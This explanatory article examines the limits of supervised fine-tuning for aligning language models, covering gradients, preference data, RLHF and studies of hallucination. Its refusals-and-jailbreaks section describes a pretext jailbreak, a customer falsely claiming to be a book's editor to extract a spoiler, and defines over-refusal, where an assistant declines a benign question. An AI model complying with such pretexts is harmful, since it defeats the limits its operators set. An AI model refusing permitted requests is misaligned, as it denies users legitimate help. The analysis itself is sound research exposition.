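# The Limits of Supervised Fine-Tuning for Alignment: Missing Negative Feedback, Single Reference Answers and Jailbreaks

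## What supervised fine-tuning does

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model by example. Developers start with a model that has already learned to continue text, collect prompts with an answer to each, and adjust the model to make those answers more probable after those prompts. Much of the change from a text predictor to an assistant that replies to questions comes from SFT. Developers also use it for alignment, the effort to make a model behave as the people who build and use it intend, which includes declining requests that could cause harm.

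Researchers disagree about how far training on examples alone can align a model. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recalls that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a popular phrase in the months after ChatGPT came out (instruction tuning is another name for SFT), and thinks the evidence has since gone against it. Much of the disagreement is about how a single training step changes the probabilities of different answers, which is simple enough to work out by hand.

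### From next tokens to whole answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into positive probabilities that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. To write an answer, the model draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

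The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication. If the first token has probability 0.5, the second has 0.8 given the first, and the third has 0.9 given the first two, the three-token answer has probability 0.36. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, the model $\pi$ gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

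Real answers often run to hundreds of tokens, so any particular one is extremely improbable, and what counts is how the probabilities compare.

Pretraining, the first and usually by far the longest phase, fits these probabilities to a very large body of text. At each position, the training program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. The three-token answer above has a loss of about 1.02. If the model had given every token a probability of 1, the loss would be zero.

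Before fine-tuning, a pretrained model continues the text it is given, and an answer is only one way to continue a question. In an example from Lambert's book, a model given "What is the capital of France?" may well produce "What is the capital of Germany?", followed by similar questions about other European countries. The book also includes real output from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and a note about the Gregorian calendar. Both continuations resemble text on the internet, so they are not failures by the standard of pretraining.

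SFT keeps the loss and changes the text. The new material consists of demonstrations, each of them a prompt paired with one answer, the reference answer, that the model should learn to reproduce. The training program usually leaves the prompt out of the loss, as both Lambert and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explain, because the aim is to learn to reply to users and there is no need to predict what they will type. The loss for one demonstration is then

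$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Developers also adjust the model in smaller steps during SFT than in pretraining, to preserve what it has already learned. For OLMo 2, an open model, Lambert gives a peak learning rate (the size of each step) of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT.

### One training step, by hand

To lower the loss, the program needs its gradient: how much the loss would change if each logit rose slightly. For a single token, writing the softmax out turns the loss into minus the target's logit plus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials. Differentiating that gives a short rule. If $p_k$ is the current probability of option $k$, then

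$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - 1 \ \text{ for the target}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k \ \text{ for everything else.}$$

In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) write the same rule as $p_k - Q_k$, where $Q$ is the distribution that the loss steers the model towards. In ordinary SFT, $Q$ is "one-hot", with probability 1 on the token in the demonstration and 0 on every other token. Each step moves the logits against the gradient, so the target token's logit rises and every other token's logit falls in proportion to that token's current probability.

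An invented example makes the consequence visible. Suppose someone asks an assistant what to do about a neighbour's dog that barks all night, and suppose, unrealistically, that only four answers exist and that each whole answer has a logit of its own. The demonstration contains the advice to keep a log of the noise and ring the council. One step of size 1 then does this:

| Answer | Before | Gradient | After | Relative change |
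|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to the neighbour (good, not the reference) | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.30 | −40% |
| Keep a log and ring the council (the reference) | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.44 | +122% |
| Ask for mediation (also correct) | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.16 | −18% |
| Slip the dog sleeping pills (harmful) | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.09 | −10% |

The friendly chat, which is good advice, loses about 40% of its probability, while the sleeping pills lose about 10%. The loss function pushes the more likely answer down further, regardless of its quality. If the 0.50 and the 0.10 were swapped, the sleeping pills would have the larger drop.

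The harmful answer does keep getting less likely. After two more steps of the same size, the reference has a probability of about 0.74, the chat 0.12 and the sleeping pills 0.05. With enough repetition, the probability of every answer except the reference tends to zero. But the harmful answer becomes less likely only because the probabilities must add up to 1, and its probability falls more slowly than those of the better alternatives. As a result, the harmful share of the model's non-reference answers rises from one in eight at the start to one in five after three steps.

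The example is artificial in two ways. A real model can't adjust the probability of each whole answer separately, because answers share tokens and parameters, so raising the probability of one can raise or lower that of others. Training also runs token by token, so it penalizes alternatives at a finer grain than the table suggests. An equally good answer that begins with a different word loses probability at that first word. Xie and colleagues point out that the token in a demonstration "is rarely the only valid continuation", since most prompts allow several phrasings and several correct lines of reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced LLMs* (2024), a survey, makes the same point about synonyms, and *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the loss ignores every plausible answer missing from the dataset.

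How much harm this does in practice is less clear. In an essay on why chatbots might need reinforcement learning, Yoav Goldberg (2023) calls the objection "very intuitive" but says it never convinced him, because supervised learning works so well anyway.

Part of the problem also comes from the data. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a more general form of the loss, which replaces the single target token with a distribution of observed tokens. The gradient of this loss is zero when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If a thousand people had answered the question about the dog, SFT would move the model towards their mix of answers, and the friendly chat would keep its share of that mix. The friendly chat looks wrong in the table only because the dataset has one reply per prompt. A larger set of good answers would fix that, but it would still contain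 no record of the sleeping pills.

### Demonstrations, preference pairs and scores

Developers also commonly use preference pairs and scores to give a model feedback on its answers. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. A score is a number assigned to a single answer. The score can come from a person, an automatic check (such as whether a sum is right or a program runs) or a reward model, which is a second model that grades answers.

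| Kind of data | What one record contains | What one record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A prompt and an answer to reproduce | Whether any other answer is good, bad or nearly as good |
| Preference pair | A prompt, two answers and a mark on the better one | Whether either answer is acceptable, and how wide the gap is |
| Score | A prompt, one answer and a number | What a better answer would look like |

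Developers usually use preference pairs to train a reward model. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ at $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If a judge prefers the friendly chat to the sleeping pills and both start with equal scores, one training step of size 1, again with scores that can move independently, raises the chat's score by 0.5 and lowers the pills' score by 0.5. The predicted probability that the judge prefers the chat rises from 50% to 73%, and the other two answers' scores don't change. Unlike the demonstration, even one such pair provides negative feedback on a particular answer.

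Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so a pair of bad answers can produce exactly the same update as a pair of excellent ones. A single comparison also doesn't show how large the difference is, but many judgements together do. If judges choose the chat 99 times in 100, the two scores have to end up about 4.6 apart.

Once developers can score answers, they can use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and the training program adjusts it according to their scores. Each complete sampled answer is called a rollout. In the simplest version of the method, the average push on an answer's logit is its probability times the difference between its score and the average score, $p_k(r_k - \bar r)$. If the three acceptable answers about the dog score 1 and the sleeping pills score 0, one step of size 1 from the original probabilities lowers the sleeping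 pills from 0.10 to about 0.09. The friendly chat rises slightly to 0.51, and the other two answers hardly move. One step of SFT lowers the harmful answer by nearly the same amount, but it affects the other answers differently.

The formula also shows that the model learns nothing when all the rollouts get the same score, because every difference is zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on reinforcement learning, describes a model whose search queries were so malformed that every rollout failed the same format check and the reward stayed flat. After a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed and others failed, which gave RL differences in score to learn from. Unlike a score, a demonstration can show the model an answer that it would hardly ever have produced by itself.

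Judgements are also practical to collect, because both people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one much more easily than they can write a good one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this among the main reasons why preference data work so well.

### Where SFT sits in the training of a model

The familiar order of these stages dates from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which described how OpenAI had built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In the first stage, a team of 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a pretrained model, on a set of about 13,000 prompts. In the second, the model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked the answers, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model. The third stage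 used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The model answered the prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an RL algorithm adjusted the model to score higher. People call the second and third stages together reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The contractors wrote answers in the first stage and judged answers in the second, mostly from models that had already been through SFT. The low-ranked answers therefore showed the kinds of mistakes the model made. Researchers call this on-policy data because it comes from the model being trained, not from people or another model.

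That three-stage sequence became the standard but has since been replaced. Lambert traces the changes through published recipes. Tülu 3, an open recipe from late 2024, used around a million demonstrations, most of them written by other models, then around a million preference pairs, and then a short run of RL on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. Most of the training effort for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went into that last kind of RL. Near the end, its developers sampled answers from the model, kept the ones that passed a filter, and ran SFT on roughly 800,000 of them. The filter used information about which answers were bad, but the SFT stage used only the answers that passed.

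The recipes of 2026 differ again. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes SFT, then RL with checkable rewards, then distillation from a group of specialised teacher models. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports SFT, then distillation, then RL with several kinds of reward, including RLHF. In this sort of distillation, the student model writes the text and a teacher supplies probabilities for the possible next tokens at each step. In Xie and colleagues' terms, the target $Q$ is no longer one-hot, so a good alternative that the teacher also favours need not lose probability. For reasoning models and agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools), *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference tuning and go straight to RL.

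Laboratories use different training recipes, as Lambert says. These recipes all include an SFT stage near the start and follow it with other stages. A criticism of SFT therefore applies to only one stage of training, and it matters most where developers rely on that stage for something the later ones do not supply.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

That reliance is most contentious in safety. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers often do this by demonstration, writing a list of requests the model should decline and pairing each with a polite refusal.

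Suppose a bookshop wants its assistant never to give away the ending of a mystery novel. It collects a few hundred questions such as "Who is the murderer?" and pairs each with a reply like "I'd rather not spoil it for you." After SFT, the assistant declines these questions. Then a customer claims to be the book's editor and asks for a confession letter in the murderer's voice, to check it against the last chapter. If the assistant writes it, the customer has found a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The opposite error is over-refusal, as when the assistant won't say who wrote the novel because the question resembles the ones it was trained to decline. Anthropic, which reports over-refusal rates for its Claude models, defines the term as "refusing to respond to benign prompts".

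Under the SFT loss, a refusal demonstration is a reference answer, not negative feedback, which would signal that a particular output is wrong or unwanted. The spoiler loses probability in proportion to how likely it was, as does every other reply. The editor's request is a different prompt, so the loss for the listed questions has no term for it, and whether the refusal carries over depends on how the model generalises from the prompts it saw. Jailbreaks remain a practical concern for the most capable models. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes testing the model again on jailbreaks from earlier rounds and running new automated attacks to look for others.

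Critics of supervised fine-tuning make three charges. The first is that it gives no negative feedback, because the model sees only answers to copy and never gets a signal to avoid a particular output. The second is that a single reference answer doesn't show how much better one answer is than another, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls the method's main limitation. The third is that no list of unsafe requests paired with refusals can stop jailbreaks, because an attacker can always ask in a way the list doesn't cover.

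## The view that models need wrong answers and comparisons

People who accept these charges want developers to train models on judgements of their own answers as well as on demonstrations. Goldberg made this case in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* in April 2023. RL is much harder to do than SFT, because a score arrives only at the end of an answer, so the training program has to work out which parts earned it, and human scores are slow and expensive to collect. A company could instead pay people to write good answers and train the model to copy them, and at first Goldberg couldn't see why that wasn't enough. He counts any method with an external scorer as RL, whatever the algorithm, so he is asking whether a model needs someone to judge what it writes.

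His main answer comes from a talk by John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT. Schulman gave the talk at the University of California, Berkeley, on 19 April, according to Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

### Goldberg's arguments

Goldberg gives three arguments. One is the objection about alternative wordings, which he finds intuitive but unconvincing. He adds that a demonstration's writer may choose a phrasing that is hard for the model to learn, even though the model could already produce an equally good one.

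He takes the lack of negative feedback more seriously. Suppose a hotel trains an assistant to handle refunds, which its policy caps at £50. Every demonstration shows a refund below £50. The rule "refund up to £50" fits all the demonstrations, but so does "refund whatever the guest asks for", and more demonstrations of the same kind won't show which is right. If the assistant can propose a £400 refund and a manager marks it wrong, that one attempt is enough to rule out the second rule.

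Goldberg describes the same problem in terms of a careless or hostile teacher, who can mislead a learner indefinitely by withholding the examples that matter. The teacher can no longer do this once the learner can ask questions and the teacher has to answer truthfully. Learning theory has exact versions of this claim. Goldberg believes it is part of the reason to use RL, though he grants that real demonstrators may not be so negligent.

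He calls Schulman's argument the core one. It applies when a model has to answer a factual question from memory, but not when the model summarises a supplied text or writes a story.

### Questions the model cannot answer

According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman described a pretrained model in his talk as a kind of knowledge graph, a web of linked facts, and fine-tuning as teaching the model to use that web to answer questions. A demonstration that contains a fact has a different effect depending on whether the web already includes that fact.

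A fine-tuning example might pair the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the reference answer "Sci-Fi". The pretraining text contained this fact many times, so training on the example makes the model more likely to answer such questions with what it has stored. Developers want this behavior to carry over to other questions.

Suppose a training example asks "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" and gives the answer "Solo", but the pretraining text never mentioned the film. The reference answer is true. As before, the training step raises the probability of "Solo" and lowers the probability of everything else, including "I don't know". The model may simply memorise the pair, which Goldberg considers harmless but not very useful, since developers want it to answer questions outside the training set. If it does generalise, it can learn to produce a plausible film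 title when it has no stored answer, which is why Goldberg writes that "supervised training teaches the model to lie".

The people writing demonstrations usually can't tell which of these situations they are in, and neither can another model writing them. In 2023 many developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Schulman and Goldberg both predicted that those models would learn to make things up, because they had stored fewer facts than ChatGPT or different ones. Goldberg added that they might also learn to decline questions they could have answered, wherever ChatGPT had declined them.

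Leo Gao (2021) had already made a broader version of the argument in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (behaviour cloning means training on demonstrations). An expert rarely needs to ask for information, so a model that copies the expert will rarely ask either, even when it has much less information. It will instead guess what is missing and act as confidently as someone who knew. Gao's main worry was that nothing flags the guess when it happens. The opposite error is also possible, since a model that is better at mental arithmetic than its demonstrator will use a calculator too often.

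Scores can help here without anyone having to look inside the model. Goldberg suggests a high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for "I don't know" and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. Say these are 1, 0 and −3. If the model's answer is right with probability $p$, then answering earns on average

$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3,$$

which is better than the zero for abstaining only if $p$ is above 0.75. RL with these scores favours answering when the model is usually right and abstaining when it isn't. The result depends heavily on the numbers, though. If a wrong answer scores 0, the same as "I don't know", a guess can never do worse than abstaining, and RL will encourage guessing too.

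Goldberg doesn't think RL alone can teach a model to say "I don't know". If the model never writes the phrase, the scorer can't reward it, so he proposes some SFT first to introduce it. Schulman similarly argues that demonstrations can teach a model how to express doubt, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake, and that RL can teach it when to do so.

Goldberg says that this argument "provably holds", which is too strong, because it assumes that developers can't find out what the model knows and that the model learns a habit of guessing instead of just storing the new fact. In a comment under the essay, one reader asked why training that adjusts all of a model's weights wouldn't add the missing fact, as pretraining does. Answering that objection needed an experiment. Another reader pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT evaluation, the SFT models made things up less often than the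 RLHF models. This is evidence against the view that RLHF reduces fabrication on every kind of task. But Ouyang and colleagues measured fabrication on tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, and Goldberg's argument doesn't cover those tasks.

### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran an experiment on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. They used short questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, and first measured what the model knew. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. If all 170 answers were wrong, they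 classed the fact as unknown, which happened for about 36% of the questions.

The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They tested the fine-tuned models on questions whose answers weren't in the training data, so the models had to rely on what they had learned before fine-tuning.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions had dropped. A model trained only on unknown facts did worst. Its overall accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% at the end, and its accuracy on questions that the original model had answered reliably fell from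 95.6% to 55.8%.

The relationship was close to linear. Learning a whole dataset of known facts added 7.3 percentage points to test accuracy, and learning a whole dataset of unknown facts subtracted 8.3. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy by about 3 points on kinds of question that were absent from training. For example, learning where an obscure village is could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as evidence for the conjecture that the model was learning a general habit of answering without grounds.

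They also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". Multiplying out their figures for a training set with half its facts unknown gives these shares of all test questions:

| Training answers for unknown facts | When training stopped | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Early | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| The correct answer | After 50 passes | 39% | 61% | 0% |
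| "I don't know" | Early | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| "I don't know" | After 50 passes | 34% | 21% | 44% |

The relabelling cut wrong answers by more than half, but it also cut right answers by a few points. This is good evidence that correct demonstrations can be the wrong thing to train on. It also weakens Goldberg's claim that developers must use RL, because the relabelled data are ordinary demonstrations. The researchers could write them because they had checked the model's own answers against the truth, using more than 15 million queries in total. They still needed information about the model's mistakes, but they used it to choose the demonstrations. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Llama 3's developers did something related when they matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

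The study used only one model and short factual questions. A follow-up, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), covers more models and casts doubt on Schulman's explanation. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of up to 8 billion parameters on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training data contained no unknown facts.

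To find the cause, they invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names like "Bergadena", a cross between Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random labels like "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, training on the name-like places lowered the model's accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, while training on the random labels lowered it by at most 4. A general habit of guessing doesn't explain this difference, because in both cases SFT trained the model to answer questions it couldn't have known the answers to.

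Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name, and the damage was greater when the model's internal representations of the invented places were more similar to those of real cities. At 10,000 facts, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, from the least similar names to the most. They attribute this to interference, in which learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece because the model stores the two names in similar ways.

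The remedy they tested also uses no wrong answers. They trained the model briefly on known facts, saved a copy, and then trained the model further with a penalty for output probabilities that differed from the copy's. This self-distillation reduced the loss from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

The effect that Schulman and Goldberg predicted is real, but at least some of it looks like forgetting. A defender of their account could say that a habit learned on strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" might not carry over to ordinary names, and that the experiment measured damage to facts the model knew, while the original worry was about questions it can't answer. Kang and colleagues (2024), whose work Gekhman and colleagues describe, support that worry more directly. They found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions in the style of the answers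 paired with unfamiliar questions in training. Interference may not be the only cause of the forgetting. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that newly learned answers become much more probable even in unrelated contexts.

### Small errors and serious ones

Comparisons matter for a different reason, which doesn't depend on what the model knows. Some departures from a reference answer are trivial and others are serious, but the SFT loss treats them alike. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) lists making up facts as an important error and choosing a different synonym as an unimportant one.

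Suppose the reference summary of a long post about a rent dispute is "Landlord is raising my rent by £50". The model gives "raising" a probability of 0.6 and "increasing" 0.3 for the verb. It gives "£50" a probability of 0.6 and "£500" 0.3 for the amount. The loss is 0.51 in both places, and the gradient on the alternative's logit is 0.3 in both, so SFT discourages a harmless synonym as strongly as a tenfold error in the rent increase.

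Human comparisons can separate a harmless rewording of the reference summary from a factual error. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers the higher-scoring one. If judges split evenly between "raising" and "increasing", the two summaries get the same score, which can be set at 0. If 95% of judges prefer the summary with £50 to the one with £500, the £500 summary's score is lower by $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.94. The scores also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. Suppose a fourth summary, which says the landlord has evicted the writer, loses to the £500 version 80% of the time. Its score is then about −4.33, and the reference should beat it in about 99% of comparisons.

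Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model in this way and then used RL to raise its scores, with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and the model can set every probability freely, the best compromise multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With $\beta = 1$ and just three possible summaries, the outcome is:

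| Summary | SFT model | Score | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord is raising my rent by £50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Landlord is increasing my rent by £50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Landlord is raising my rent by £500 | 0.20 | −2.94 | 0.01 |

The false summary all but disappears, and the two true ones keep their ratio of five to three.

The gap between two scores reflects how consistently judges prefer one answer, not how much better it is. If every judge spots both a misspelled name and a dangerous drug dose, an answer with either mistake loses every comparison with a clean answer, so those comparisons can't show that the dose matters more. The Decoder reports that Schulman made a related complaint in his talk, saying that OpenAI's ranking-based reward model gave no effective signal of how much better one answer was. His remedy for made-up facts needs that information because it depends on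 how much worse a wrong answer is than an admission of ignorance. Judges may also lack the knowledge to check a claim, in which case they reward what sounds right.

### How much human feedback improved the models

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to copy the short summaries that Reddit users had added to their own posts, then trained some of the models further with human comparisons. They asked people to choose between each model's summary and the writer's own. If a model imitated the writers perfectly, people would prefer its summaries half the time. They preferred a supervised model's summaries 43% of the time, and those of a model a tenth of its size, trained with human feedback, 61% of the time.

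The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between the two methods for models with 6.7 billion parameters. Even after a correction for length, people preferred the larger feedback model's summaries to the writers' about 65% of the time. This result is hard to get from imitation alone, because a model that copies its demonstrations also copies the poor ones. A reward model can give higher scores to answers that are better than any the demonstrators wrote.

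InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to general requests. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, human judges preferred its answers to those of a 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4% of the time (±2 points). The SFT model was already clearly better than GPT-3, even when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt. Judges who had labelled the training data agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and a separate group who had produced no training data had similar preferences.

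These experiments are strong evidence that people prefer answers from RLHF after SFT to answers from SFT alone, but weaker evidence about why. The RLHF models learned from tens of thousands of extra prompts and a large set of human rankings, and nobody spent the same money on more or better demonstrations for the SFT model. SFT also got some help, since the researchers chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score. RLHF adds wrong answers, comparisons and practice on the model's own output at once, so we can't tell from the win rate how much each contributed.

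### Single-path dependency

A 2026 version of the complaint puts SFT and RL in the same equation. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, write the SFT gradient as if the model had sampled its own answers and received a reward for them:

$$\nabla L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

Here $y^*$ is the reference answer, and $\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]$ is 1 if the sampled answer matches it exactly and 0 otherwise. In the barking dog example, ringing the council gets a reward of 1, while a friendly chat with the neighbour and drugging the dog both get 0. Each prompt has one rewarded answer, and the training signal contains no comparison among the others, which Gan and colleagues call "single-path dependency".

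They also attribute what they call gradient explosion to the fraction $1/\pi(y \mid x)$, which becomes very large when the reference answer is improbable. This claim is less convincing, because an improbable answer is also rarely sampled, and the two effects cancel. SFT itself never samples answers from the model, and its gradient on a single logit can't exceed 1 in size. Their point about rewards doesn't depend on this fraction.

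Gan and colleagues' alternative, Group Fine-Tuning (GFT), collects eight answers to each prompt: one from the dataset, three from a stronger model and four from the model in training. It scores each answer and directly lowers the probability of those that score below the group's average. In their mathematics tests, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 46.5% on the MATH benchmark before fine-tuning, 60.7% after SFT and 70.5% after GFT. When they removed the group comparison but kept GFT's cap on large updates, the model scored 63.9%, so most of the gain over SFT depended on comparing answers.

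The mix of answers in each group also affected the results. Across three mathematics tests, the model averaged 24.8% when trained on groups of only demonstrations, 30.8% with only its own answers, and 45.6% with six of its own answers and two demonstrations. Groups of only demonstrations probably did worst because demonstrations are nearly all correct, which leaves few differences in score to learn from.

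GFT did not always beat SFT. On MATH, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters scored 46.5% with SFT and 44.8% with GFT. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters. Mathematical answers are also easy to check, whereas the complaint about a single reference answer matters most for open-ended advice, which has no such check.

### Why lowering every other answer is not enough

One objection is that negative feedback is unnecessary with enough SFT. In the dog example, repeated steps of SFT made the harmful answer steadily less likely, although no demonstration mentioned it.

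Raising the probability of the reference answer lowers the total probability of all other answers, but not necessarily the probability of each bad one. A wrong answer that closely resembles the reference may lose little probability or even gain some, because the two share words and the model computes their probabilities with the same parameters. People are also most likely to believe wrong answers of this kind.

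Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured this on school science questions. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on up to 6,615 questions with the correct answers. On test questions, the correct answers became more likely and irrelevant text became less likely, but the most plausible wrong answers stayed almost as likely as before. Accuracy rose from 60% to 66%.

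They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on wrong answers to the same questions. To choose between the options on a test question, they took the log-probability that the first copy gave each option and subtracted the second copy's. An option that both copies gave a high probability therefore lost its advantage. Accuracy reached 81%. The improvement came suddenly. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points, whereas doubling the number of correct answers typically added less than one. Replacing the first copy with the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on correct answers, gave fairly similar results.

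Plausible mistakes helped most, but wrong answers taken from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano" in reply to a question about chemical compounds, still brought accuracy to 70%, above the 66% from SFT. So some of the improvement must come from something other than information about particular mistakes. Perhaps subtracting the second copy's figures corrects for phrases to which a language model gives high probability after any question. It is hard to generate answers with the method, so Hamdan and Yuret tested it only on multiple-choice questions.

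The experiment still supports the people who want negative feedback where the reply to them is weakest. SFT did take probability away from other answers, but most of it came from text that the model was unlikely to choose anyway. Hamdan and Yuret doubt that a few hundred wrong answers could have taught the model much science. They conclude that it must already have had the knowledge from pretraining, which is also assumed by researchers who think a small set of good demonstrations is enough.

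## The view that enough good demonstrations suffice

The best-known case for this view is *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, without preference pairs or RL. About three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. They proposed that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining and that fine-tuning only teaches it which style and format to answer in. If that is right, demonstrations only have to pick out a way of replying that the model already has, rather than rule out wrong answers one at a time.

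People rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and as good as or better than those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. LIMA did less well on sensitive requests. It answered 24 of 30 such prompts safely, but only six of the ten with a malicious purpose, and it was more likely to comply when that purpose was implicit. Only 13 of its training examples related to safety, so the unsafe answers may be due more to that dataset than to SFT.

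### Better teachers in place of feedback

LIMA didn't show whether feedback would have improved the model further. By 2024 many developers were collecting feedback from strong models instead of people. They ran SFT on answers from one model, the teacher, and then trained on preference labels from another, the critic. Sharma, Keh and colleagues pointed out in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) that the critic was usually the better model. ShareGPT, a popular dataset, contained answers from GPT-3.5, while the preference labels came from GPT-4, so the feedback might only have been making up for a weak teacher.

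To find out, they kept the prompts fixed and trained three copies of each base model:

- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts
- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%
- SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts

GPT-4 then judged the models on 805 new instructions. Adding feedback after SFT on GPT-3.5's demonstrations improved the results, often by more than 10 percentage points, but SFT alone on GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, the feedback added little or nothing. The test should have favoured feedback, because GPT-4 both supplied the training preferences and judged the results. Using Claude as both teacher and critic gave similar results.

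Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simulated choice among 100 answers, ranked from worst to best. The student's answers cluster around the 40th percentile and the teacher's around the 80th. Comparing pairs of the student's answers improves the student, but those pairs rarely include an answer as good as the teacher's for training to reinforce. Copying the teacher therefore works better, even though the teacher is imperfect. This explanation fits less well when GPT-4 was also the teacher, because each judged pair then included one of GPT-4's own answers.

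The base model also mattered, and changing it made far more difference than changing the preference data. Llama 7B won 45.0% of its comparisons after training on preferences between answers that included its own, and 47.6% with preference data built from Mistral 7B's answers. Mistral won 68.5% with Llama's data and 71.1% with its own.

Sharma and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to human feedback, because people may prefer longer and more detailed answers than they write themselves. GPT-4 had also been trained with RLHF, so copying its answers passed on the results of feedback that OpenAI had to collect first.

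### Memorising and generalising

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) reported a result that fits this view less well in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained a model with either SFT or RL on two tasks, then tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards by arithmetic to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed written directions through a city, using compass directions in training and relative ones, such as left and right, in the test.

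On the text version of the navigation task, the model's accuracy under the new rules was 80.8% at the start. RL raised it to 91.8%, and SFT cut it to 1.3%. Both methods started from a model that had already had some SFT, which it needed to produce answers in a usable form.

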